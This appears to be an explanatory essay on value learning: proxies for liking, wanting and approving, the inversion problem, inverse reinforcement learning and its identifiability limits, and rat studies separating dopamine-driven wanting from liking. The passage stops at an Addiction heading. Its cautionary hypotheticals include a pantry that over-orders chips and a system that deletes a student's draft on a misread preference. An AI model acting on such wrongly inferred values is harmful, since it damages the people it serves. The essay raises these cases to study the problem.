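# Learning human values from what people do, say and show

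## Liking, wanting and approving, and the signals that stand in for them

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from data about them, instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designers. The data may be purchases, clicks, answers to questions, facial expressions, or recordings from the body and brain. Sotala points out in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values, which is a basic gap in this approach.

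Researchers turned to learning because people are bad at writing goals down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable machine told to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. A designer can add prohibitions, but they block only the methods the designer thought of. Soares compares specifying goals to recognising cats in video. Writing a formal definition of a cat is nearly hopeless, so engineers train a recogniser on labelled examples. Value learning takes the same indirect approach to goals.

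Nobody can check what another person enjoys, or what she would stand by after thinking it over, the way they can check whether a video frame contains a cat. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to guess people's goals from their actions, reports that reliable labels for mental states are extremely costly to collect, and that the states themselves are ambiguous and shift during a task. A value learner therefore has to work from a proxy, an observable stand-in for the mental state. Most work so far uses behaviour as the proxy, but *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) objects that people care about much more than their actions can show. For example, someone may care whether a distant species survives but never face a choice that affects it.

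### Three states that come apart

The word "preference" covers several things. Sabrina Kavanagh, Erin Linebarger and Nandi Schoots, a team at the 2018 AI Safety Camp in Prague, proposed separating three of them. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review* includes the proposal in its survey of how 22 writers on AI safety have understood human values.

Liking is experienced pleasure or displeasure. Wanting is the motivation to seek something out, whether or not one enjoys it. This sense of wanting is narrower than the ordinary one, in which "I want to get fit" mostly reports a goal. Approving is judging on reflection that something is good, or that it fits one's goals and self-image. The distinction between liking and wanting comes from brain experiments, and approving is a third category added to it.

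With three states, each present or absent, there are eight combinations, and the team found an everyday example for every one. Five of them show the range:

| Example | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating chocolate | yes | yes | no |
| A hobby that one enjoys but rarely gets round to | yes | no | yes |
| Running, just before the runner's high | no | yes | yes |
| A drug that an addict has stopped enjoying | no | yes | no |
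| Working | no | no | yes |

The argument needs each row to hold for only one person, so it still stands even though many people like their work and some eat chocolate without guilt. An observer who counted the addict's doses would conclude that the drug mattered more to him than almost anything else. If the same observer saw how rarely the guitar's owner played it, they would conclude that the owner did not care for music.

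Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots give examples showing that liking, wanting and approving do not determine one another, so a system that has measured one cannot simply infer the other two. They conclude that the three states are independent, which examples alone cannot establish. The examples don't show how often the states diverge, and the team accepts that they influence one another, since approving of an activity may make it more pleasant. If the three agreed ninety-nine times in a hundred, a machine that measured only one would seldom go wrong. Only data on real people can show how often they actually agree.

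### The proposed signals

The team then paired each state with something a machine could record. For liking, they proposed facial expressions, body language or answers to questionnaires. For wanting, they proposed revealed preferences, which are inferred from what someone chooses or does. For approving, they proposed stated preferences, which a person reports when asked. Under this plan, a household robot would film its owner's face, watch what the owner does, and ask how much the owner approves of each possible state of the living room. It would then put the three results on a common scale and combine them by some rule.

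People use much the same evidence to work out what a friend would like, so it is plausible to pair these signals with liking, wanting and approving. Each pairing is still a hypothesis and could be wrong for a different reason.

Using faces as a signal of liking assumes that faces and bodies indicate pleasure and pain, and that software can classify expressions well enough to be useful. The team cited a study of labour pain for the first assumption and a study of expression recognition in domestic robots for the second. Either assumption could be true without the other. For example, software might identify every smile correctly even if half the smiles were only polite. Questionnaires are also an odd fit for this group, because an answer on a form is a statement and has the weaknesses of statements. If people's ratings of their pleasure agree with what they say they approve of, that may be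 partly because of how they tend to answer questions.

A record of choices reflects a mixture of motives and circumstances, although the framework holds that wanting must precede every action. A soldier may carry out an order without liking it, wanting it or approving of it. People also act out of habit or on false beliefs, or take the second-best option because the best is not available. Sometimes they act on what they approve of instead of what they want, as when a dieter walks past a bakery. Calling every choice "wanting" therefore assumes an answer to the question of what led to it.

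Statements have the most familiar defects. People lie, leave out things they have not thought of, or do not know what they prefer. Turchin and Denkenberger also report the economist Robin Hanson's harsher view that most declared values are rationalisations that make the speaker socially acceptable. If he is right, a machine that relies on stated preferences learns what a person's circle approves of, which may differ from what the person approves of.

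### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, named the difficulty that all these pairings share. An inversion problem is a task whose target is an unmeasured mental state that must be inferred from the behaviour it causes, whereas a pure prediction problem targets the behaviour itself. Engineers easily mistake an inversion problem for a prediction problem, because they can check predictions of behaviour against fresh data, and a good score looks like success.

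Kleinberg et al. compare behavioural data to sonar echoes. A submarine commander wants a picture of the surrounding water but has only the time that sound takes to return. To get a distance, the instruments multiply that time by the speed of sound and halve the result. The speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, so the conversion needs a physical model. At 1,500 metres per second, an echo after two seconds means an object 1,500 metres away; with the wrong speed, the calculated distance is wrong. Kleinberg et al. argue that in many applications behavioural data also need a model, even though, unlike echo times, they seem to need none.

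Their main example is a fictional smart pantry that observes what its owner eats, is meant to learn the owner's preferences, and keeps the kitchen stocked. The milk never runs out, and the pantry orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to enjoy. But the owner cannot resist Doritos tortilla chips and will finish any bag within reach. The owner used to manage this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry registers the empty bags and orders more, then larger ones, and the owner eats far more Doritos than he or she wants to. This does not benefit the manufacturer, which profits only if owners are pleased enough to buy again or tell their friends. The owner had hoped the pantry would learn what he or she wants to eat, but it has learned what he or she actually eats.

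The owner likes Doritos and strongly wants them, but disapproves of eating so many. The old arrangement worked because buying and eating were separate acts, and the owner chose deliberately when buying but couldn't hold back when eating. The pantry now does the buying based on what it observes the owner eating, which removes the one behaviour that used to show the owner's restraint.

Kleinberg et al. define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, which comes close to approving. They concede that no one can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". Their definition is a decision about which state a machine should infer, and skill at inversion can't settle that decision. A designer who put pleasure first might judge the large bags more favorably.

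The target can also be expertise rather than a preference. Hospitals that automate the reading of X-rays want the software to have radiologists' expertise, but they usually train it on radiologists' diagnoses. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Software that predicts diagnoses perfectly will also reproduce the errors radiologists make when tired, and as far as Kleinberg et al. know, developers typically do not record how long the radiologist had been working.

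Kleinberg et al. suspect that inversion problems outnumber pure prediction problems, perhaps by a wide margin, because they struggled to think of cases in which behaviour plainly reflects a mental state. That is an impression from collecting examples, and in their own pantry example, the milk can be handled without inferring mental states. Still, the problem has persisted through several generations of software. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that personal AI systems still model what users do and ignore why. For example, a student with too many commitments has a chatbot do her homework, although she wants to master the subject. An assistant that goes by her behaviour will offer to do the next assignment as well. Zhao and colleagues built a system that groups many observations of a user and infers motives from them. In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, its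 inferences averaged 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for an earlier method. They averaged 1.30 for accuracy, against 1.72 for the earlier method, though Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as a sacrifice. The ratings were themselves human judgements, since nobody has a record of the true motives.

### The rule for inferring a state from a signal

Probability theory has a general form for such inferences, Bayes' rule:

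P(state | signal, context) ∝ P(signal | state, context) × P(state | context)

The left side is the posterior, the probability that a person is in some mental state given the signal and the circumstances. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is how probable the signal would be if the person were in that state. The second, the prior, is how common the state is in such circumstances before seeing any signal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies the two factors for every candidate state and then rescales the products to add up to one.

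With two candidate states, the rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Suppose the pantry starts at even odds on whether its owner approves of having large bags in the house, then observes an empty bag. The owner finishes any bag within reach, so the probability of an empty bag is, say, 0.95 whether or not the owner approves. The ratio is one, so the odds stay even. They would stay even after a thousand empty bags, which is why Kleinberg et al. insist that more data alone are not a solution.

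Now suppose the pantry records the owner choosing a small bag in a shop where large ones are also available. If an owner who approves of large bags would make that choice 20% of the time, and one who does not would make it 80% of the time, a single purchase lowers the probability of approval from 50% to 20%. These figures are invented, but in general a signal's usefulness depends on how differently people in different states of mind would behave, which depends on the context.

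The prior can matter as much. Kleinberg et al. imagine a survey in which 50-year-old owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes have fewer misgivings. If the pantry began with an 80% probability that an athlete approves of large bags, the same small purchase would lower it only to 50%. Asking the athlete or holding back the order would then be better than acting as though the answer were certain. Kleinberg et al. argue that an inference can be useful in this way even when it cannot identify a single mental state.

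Search engines have had modest success in correcting for people's habit of clicking on results near the top of a page even when better ones are lower down. Eye-tracking studies measured this habit, and engineers improved their rankings by allowing for it. In terms of the rule, they made a result's position part of the context in the likelihood.

Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same formula, except that their prior does not depend on context. As someone sets a table, for example, their model assigns probabilities to several possible goals and updates them when the person picks up a second plate. A planning program or a language model estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each goal, and the prior can encode common sense by making a goal such as "put the food in the dishwasher" improbable. Training rewards the model for hypotheses that make the observed actions likely,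 so it needs no labels for mental states, but it does need a sound estimate of that likelihood. An estimator based on the assumption that people always act in line with their considered goals would wrongly count eating a bag of Doritos as evidence that the person approves of eating it.

Each kind of study of human signals bears on some part of Bayes' rule. Laboratory experiments and emotion research address the likelihood. Investigators bring about a state, or establish it by other means, and record how often the smile or the choice follows. Surveys can supply the prior if people's answers are trustworthy, which is again a question about a likelihood. Field audits compare two signals from the same people and expose cases where someone has assumed the wrong likelihood for one of them. Tests of emotion classifiers check whether a machine has recorded the signal correctly, and learning experiments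 check whether a machine acts better after drawing the inference.

### Reward functions, planners and inverse reinforcement learning

The likelihood of a choice depends on a reward function, R, which gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is to the person. In the pantry example, R might give eating a small bag of Doritos a modest positive number and eating the last third of a large bag a negative one.

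A planner, p, is the process that turns the reward function, R, into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write this as p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy, a complete description of what they do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. For example, one planner might weigh every later consequence, while another might take whatever is most rewarding at the moment.

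Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal, which in effect assumes a flawless planner. IRL is attractive for value learning because nobody has to write the rewards by hand, but *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the learned rewards generally have no explicit link to particular human values.

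The planner determines the likelihood of a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann spell this out: to find the probability of a policy given a reward function, one has to sum over all the planners the person might have, weighting each by its probability,

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and without some assumption about P(p) the sum has no defined value. An IRL system that takes the pantry's owner for a flawless planner will conclude from the empty bags that large bags of Doritos are good for the owner. Give the system a planner that loses control whenever a bag is within reach, and the same empty bags are compatible with an owner who wishes they had never been in the house.

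## What can be inferred from choices in theory

Most IRL systems use a planner that sums up a person's rationality in one number. Under this softmax model, a person in situation s takes action a with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(b × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s. It is the sum of the immediate reward and all later rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. The number b is the person's degree of rationality. At b = 0 the person picks at random, and as b increases, the person chooses the best action more reliably.

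Economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains how their interpretations differ. Economists assume that people always choose the best option, but that their choices look random because the observer doesn't know everything they know, such as how hungry they are that evening. One early branch of IRL treats this apparent randomness as error. Both interpretations give the same probabilities for a single choice with no later consequences.

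Suppose someone with a bowl of crisps within reach eats them 80% of the time and leaves them 20% of the time. The odds are four to one, and dividing one softmax probability by the other gives

exp(b × [Q(eat) − Q(leave)]) = 4

so b times the difference in value is ln 4, or about 1.39. If b is 1, eating beats leaving the bowl by 1.39 units. If b is 0.5, the person chooses more sloppily, and it takes a bigger difference, 2.77, to produce the same 80%. If b is −1, the difference is −1.39: leaving the bowl would be better, and the person tends to pick the worse option. Another year of watching would pin down the 80% more exactly and reveal nothing about b.

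A mistake about the size of a positive b stretches or shrinks the scale but keeps the options in the same order. This doesn't matter if a machine only has to rank one person's options, but it causes problems if the machine compares people or if b varies from one kind of decision to another. A mistake about the sign of b reverses the order of the person's options.

### What a known choice rule leaves open

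Grant the observer the right b, say 1. Choices still reveal only how the actions available in one situation compare with each other. As Rawat and Rust show, the softmax formula then reduces to

ln [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

For the crisps, the difference in value between eating them and leaving them is 1.39. Eating could be worth 1.39 and leaving them 0, which would make the crisps a treat. But eating could equally be worth −0.61 and leaving them −2, in which case seeing the bowl causes an unpleasant craving and eating only relieves it. A helpful machine would put the bowl out more often in the first case and hide it in the second.

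With S situations and A actions in each, behaviour supplies S × (A − 1) independent numbers, while a reward function contains S × A. Behaviour therefore falls short by one number per situation. To see what that freedom allows, give every situation an arbitrary number h(s) and change the reward function to

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × E[h(s′) | s, a] − h(s)

where β is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation and E stands for the expected value. The new reward function pays a bonus for arriving in a situation and takes it back one step later. Over any plan the bonuses cancel, except for the h of the starting point, which every plan loses alike. The person's behaviour stays exactly the same.

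*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from a trivial member of this family, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If the person eats the crisps 80% of the time, eating them gets −0.22 and leaving them gets −1.61. This reward function fits the choices perfectly but contains no information beyond the 80%. The paper proves that it is still good enough for comparing plans, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

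The bonuses in r_h cancel only under the old probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. When those probabilities change, two reward functions that both fit everything a person has done so far can predict different behavior. A value learner usually creates such new circumstances, as the smart pantry did when it took over the shopping.

A unique answer takes extra restrictions. Rawat and Rust go through the usual ones:

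- The modeller assumes that rewards depend on a few parameters in a known way.
- The modeller fixes the reward of one action in every situation, typically the reward of doing nothing, which supplies exactly the one missing number per situation.
- The observer watches the same person in two environments that work differently enough, which settles the rewards up to a constant.

Economists usually also take the discount factor as known and assume that people's beliefs about consequences match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call the assumption that doing nothing is worth zero "far from innocuous". If leaving the bowl is actually worth −2, a model that sets it to zero still fits the 80% perfectly, but it makes the other choice look good when it is only less bad than leaving the bowl.

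### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann considered an observer who knows nothing about the planner but has full knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy π, so further observation can't help. The observer must find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

Every reward function R passes that test, because we can define a planner that outputs π no matter which reward function it receives. The person with the crisps might value crisps, health, or an empty bowl for its own sake, and for each of these some planner leads to the same 80%.

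Regret measures how much damage this ignorance can do. A plan's regret under a reward function is the value it loses compared with the best plan available. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever plan the machine follows, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour gives that plan at least half the largest possible regret.

The bound follows because R and its negative, −R, both fit the observed choices. Whatever a plan gains under R it loses under −R, so its regrets under the two add up to the difference in value between the best plan and the worst, and at least one regret must be half that difference or more. Suppose that serving crisps is worth +1 and withholding them −1, or the reverse. The largest possible regret is 2. A machine that always serves crisps may incur this full regret, while a machine that tosses a coin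 has an average regret of 1 in either case.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat. Scientists face cheats of this sort all the time and deal with them by preferring simple hypotheses, so one might expect the same cure to work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. By that measure, the cheats are among the simplest explanations there are. They construct three:

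| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the crisps |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | The person does not care either way |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every bowl eaten and every bowl left was the right choice |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every one of those choices was the worst available |

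Each of the three pairs adds only a few lines of program to a description of π. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the description of π, because running the planner on the reward function produces π. So all three are within a few lines of the shortest possible explanation.

A sensible account of the person is likely to be longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is and where it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The account also depends on who is judging. In a 1984 study, American and Indian respondents gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. This part of the case is weaker than the rest, since nobody can write down a sensible account in full and measure its length, and Armstrong and Mindermann label the claim a conjecture.

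The paper's most damaging result, that a preference for simplicity can't separate a person's values from their exact opposite, doesn't depend on the conjecture. Negating both parts of the sensible pair (p, R) gives (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so the new pair yields the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. The crisp eater with b = −1 is an example.

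The same trick works in physics, where a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens need hardly be longer than the best combination of real laws and starting conditions. Physicists can tolerate this ambiguity because both descriptions predict the same events, but a value learner can't, because it discards the planner and acts on R.

### Normative assumptions, and how people read each other

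Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards people are likely to have or what counts as roughly rational. No amount of observed behaviour could establish these beliefs. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". Assuming that b is positive is a normative assumption, and it is enough to rule out the crisp eater who always wants the opposite. The whole softmax model is a much stronger assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong because it allows for random slips but not for systematic bias.

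The obvious objection is that people work out each other's wishes every day without any of this. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a follow-up essay, addresses this objection with an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob, believe that he has the cards, and want to flatter him by losing. The same call is consistent with both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

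Anyone who knew Alice could tell whether she loves Bob or wants his money by noticing how she responds to his flirting, what she tells her friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. The essay accepts this but argues that each of these inferences already relies on a model of how humans work. In principle, an Alice who loves Bob could behave in every situation exactly like one who wants his money, though she would not be human as people understand the word. Because people have similar models of each other, the essay calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" and says engineers should extract the assumptions people already share and build them in.

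Experience with narrow tasks supports the practical half of that claim. Google applied IRL to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that this improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. It's safe to assume that most drivers don't want to arrive late. The crisps example is harder because people disagree about whether the choice serves the person making it.

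Extracting the shared assumptions also runs into the original problem. In the discussion below the essay, a critic points out that a person's method for judging others is hidden in the same way as their preferences, and the essay's author concedes that it is no easier to extract. A language model has presumably absorbed much of this method from human writing, which would make it easy to obtain, but the method could still be wrong. When observers agree about what someone wants, their agreement shows that they share assumptions, which could be mistaken.

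The essay's solution is to look at more than behaviour. Suppose two programs play Alice's hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both make the same move, but their code shows that only the first is trying to win the money. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of that chance. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, and the essay acknowledges that reading preferences from brains this way is mostly science fiction for now.

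### Building in known biases

Another reply is to build common biases into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth $55 now. If both sums are moved 30 days into the future, the preference reverses, because the $100 is now worth $3.23 and the $110 a day later is worth $3.44. So a person can sincerely plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 when the day comes.

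Their simulated people walk around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. A naive walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in there instead. A sophisticated walker expects to be tempted and takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. From such walks, the program uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the walkers' tastes, their beliefs, how strongly they discount the future, and how much random noise affects their choices. For example, if a walker makes a detour past a noodle shop that is closed, one possible explanation is that the walker likes noodles and doesn't know the shop is closed.

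In one test the walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The program of Evans and colleagues, which did allow for it, gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. This reverses the first program's conclusion, but the probability is not much better than even. It rises if the prior gives less weight to noise.

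Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the walks, and people gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. The participants had some help, because they had already seen two walks that pointed to a preference for the café. The result supports the idea that people share a model of temptation, but it can't show that the model is accurate, since there was no real walker to ask. The design also makes a normative assumption, because the program counts the undiscounted value of a meal as what the walker prefers and treats the pull of the doughnuts at close range as a distortion. Someone who thought that the walker's true preference was what they wanted when hungry at the shop door would interpret the same walks differently.

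A known bias can even make it easier to infer what someone values. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a walker near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes in reach. A rational walker stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the walker is an optimist can infer which one it is.

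### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but a system that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

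Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to act as the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, and training adjusts it until the policy matches what the person does. The impossibility theorem still applies, so they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That alone is not enough, because a person who always maximises R and one who always minimises −R are both consistent. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks and can learn the planner from those.

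The second option is realistic in some settings. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players. The players' goal is plainly to win the game, so their serves reveal what they believe about their chances. But sport is unusual in having a known goal, and Shah and colleagues themselves note that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

They tested the method on simulated agents that were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Learning how an agent plans sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong planner. But the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network that only approximates it, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. Better networks may well shrink that loss, but the method would still need the added assumptions.

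### How a wrong model of the person spoils the result

If every available model of the person is somewhat wrong, it matters how wrong a model can be before the rewards inferred from it become useless. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate made this a separate research question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

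The crisps show that errors of similar size can have very different effects. A b of 0.5 instead of 1 doubles the inferred difference and leaves the order alone. Now suppose that eating brings 3 units of pleasure tonight and some cost tomorrow, with b = 1 and a discount factor β per day. The 80% implies that

3 − β × cost = 1.39

If β is 0.9, the harm is 1.79 and the crisps are worth it. If β is 0.5, the harm is 3.23 and the person would be better off without them, provided tonight and tomorrow count equally. In this invented example, an observer who mistook one value of β for the other would give the wrong advice.

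The data may not reveal a wrong assumption about how people choose. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, the softmax model can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, so a perfect fit is not evidence that people choose as the model assumes. If they don't, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may differ from theirs.

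### Ranges instead of single answers

Some recent work accepts that many answers fit and works out what they imply together. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) does this for AI systems, under assumptions that favour the observer. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The observer can see how well each treatment turns out, and may assume that the AI understands the treatments' effects and picks the better one. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far, but they favour opposite treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the past data narrow the AI's preference for one treatment over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer cannot tell which it will choose.

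Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the output with the smallest worst-case error across all the reward functions that fit the data. Most methods instead pick one reward function that fits and proceed as if it were the true one.

In their demonstration, a simulated person prefers one way of driving along a road to another by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that still fit give values for this preference from −0.62 to 1.02. The method outputs the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An arbitrary choice from the range could be off by about 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the feedback does not yet settle which way of driving the person prefers. A single estimate without the error bound would not show this.

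The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among those that fit, which again depends on having the right model of how the person chooses. For the crisps, with b equal to −1, 0.5 or 1, the range is −1.39 to 2.77, and the midpoint of 0.69 could be off by up to 2.08. If the observer allows every conceivable planner, every reward function fits, so the method returns the middle of the whole scale with a possible error of half the scale's length, much like the bound that Armstrong and Mindermann started from.

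## Laboratory experiments that separate liking from wanting

Watching someone eat crisps doesn't show whether they enjoy the crisps or are just relieving a craving. Experimenters can also change the chemistry of a brain and check whether eating, effort and facial reactions change together. Much of this research comes from the laboratory of Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and it began with rats, which can't say what they enjoy.

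### The taste reactivity test

Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Rats do much the same. Steiner described the infants' reactions in the early 1970s, and Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted his test to rats, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015). A thin tube carries a solution straight into the rat's mouth, so it does not have to seek food or decide to eat. Sugar makes the rat stick out its tongue rhythmically and lick its paws, bitter quinine makes it gape and rub its chin, and water mostly produces neutral mouth movements.

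In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) gave rats one millilitre of weak sugar solution over a minute and filmed their mouths from below. They went through the video frame by frame and added up the positive and negative reactions, using a scoring rule that gives frequent and rare movements equal weight. In *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens*, the scorer did not know which drug each rat had received.

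The scores rise with the sweetness of the solution. *The Good and Bad Differentially Encoded within the Subthalamic Nucleus in Rats* reports that tongue protrusions increased as the sugar concentration rose from 4% to 10% to 32%, and that quinine produced none. The signal is weaker in human infants. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* reports that infants up to six months old make only 3–5% more of these expressions for sugar solution than for water, so a single expression is weak evidence of liking.

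Castro and colleagues argue that the movements are connected to pleasure and aren't just a reflex to sweetness, because the same taste can produce opposite reactions. Rats normally gape at a very salty solution, but rats that lack salt respond to it as they do to sugar. Rats that have felt sick after a sweet taste gape the next time they taste it. When surgeons cut the connection between a rat's forebrain and its brainstem, the rat still makes both kinds of movement, but hunger no longer affects them and the rat can't learn a new aversion. The brainstem can therefore produce the movements on its own, while the forebrain adjusts them to what the food is currently worth to the animal.

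These experiments do not prove that a rat feels pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) puts "liking" in quotation marks to mean the measurable reaction, which may or may not come with a conscious feeling. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that emotions are always conscious feelings and that people's reports are the best evidence of them. Berridge replies that nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. He adds that people's reports are incomplete. In one experiment, thirsty people who saw happy faces too briefly to notice them drank more and offered more money for a drink, although their mood ratings did not change. This is a good defence of studying rats, but a machine meant to serve experienced pleasure still has to assume that the feeling accompanies the reaction.

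### Changing dopamine and opioid signals

In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge, believed that the chemical messenger dopamine produced pleasure. If so, rats without dopamine should stop reacting happily to sugar. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But when sugar solution reached their mouths through a tube, they reacted as positively as healthy rats. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their reactions could still change.

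Raising dopamine increased seeking but, again, did not increase the positive reactions. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which promotes dopamine release, made rats eat over four times as much, but it did not increase their positive reactions to sugar and may have increased the negative ones. Electrodes affect many cells at once, but a genetic experiment gave a similar result. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards*, studied mice with a mutation that slows the removal of dopamine and leaves 70% more of it between nerve cells. The mice were more motivated to get a sweet reward but did not show stronger facial reactions to sugar.

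Berridge and his colleagues concluded that dopamine gives rewards, and the cues that predict them, a motivational pull, which they named incentive salience. Even something painful can acquire this pull. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment with a rod that gave rats mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after touching it once or twice. When experimenters stimulated the amygdala, a brain region that can activate the dopamine system, as the rats encountered the rod, the rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. A system that inferred the rats' preferences from their effort would conclude that the shocks were good for them.

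Opioids, which include morphine and some chemicals the brain makes itself, do affect the facial reactions. They act at small sites called hedonic hotspots. Murata and Berridge injected an opioid drug into one part of the olfactory tubercle, a region near the base of the brain, in 13 rats. Positive reactions to sugar rose by 73% compared with a control injection. In 12 rats injected further to the side, they fell by 39%. The drug produced no reactions before the sugar arrived, so it seems to amplify pleasure rather than start it.

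The opioid evidence is less clear-cut than the dopamine evidence. Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018), in *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, found that blocking opioids at another hotspot did not by itself change rats' reactions to sugar, so ordinary liking evidently does not require opioid signals there. Castro and colleagues report that opioid stimulation of a third hotspot increased both positive reactions and the amount eaten, so liking and wanting can also rise together.

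Researchers also disagree about how dopamine affects wanting. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments by John Salamone in which changes in dopamine did not alter which food animals preferred when all of it was free, but extra dopamine made them work harder for the preferred food when it took effort to get. If dopamine mainly makes animals less sensitive to effort, their choice between two free options is safer evidence of what they prefer than how hard they work. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that the two separate mainly when an experimenter or an illness interferes with dopamine. Nearly all the animal experiments interfered with dopamine, so they show that wanting can increase without liking, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

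### Addiction

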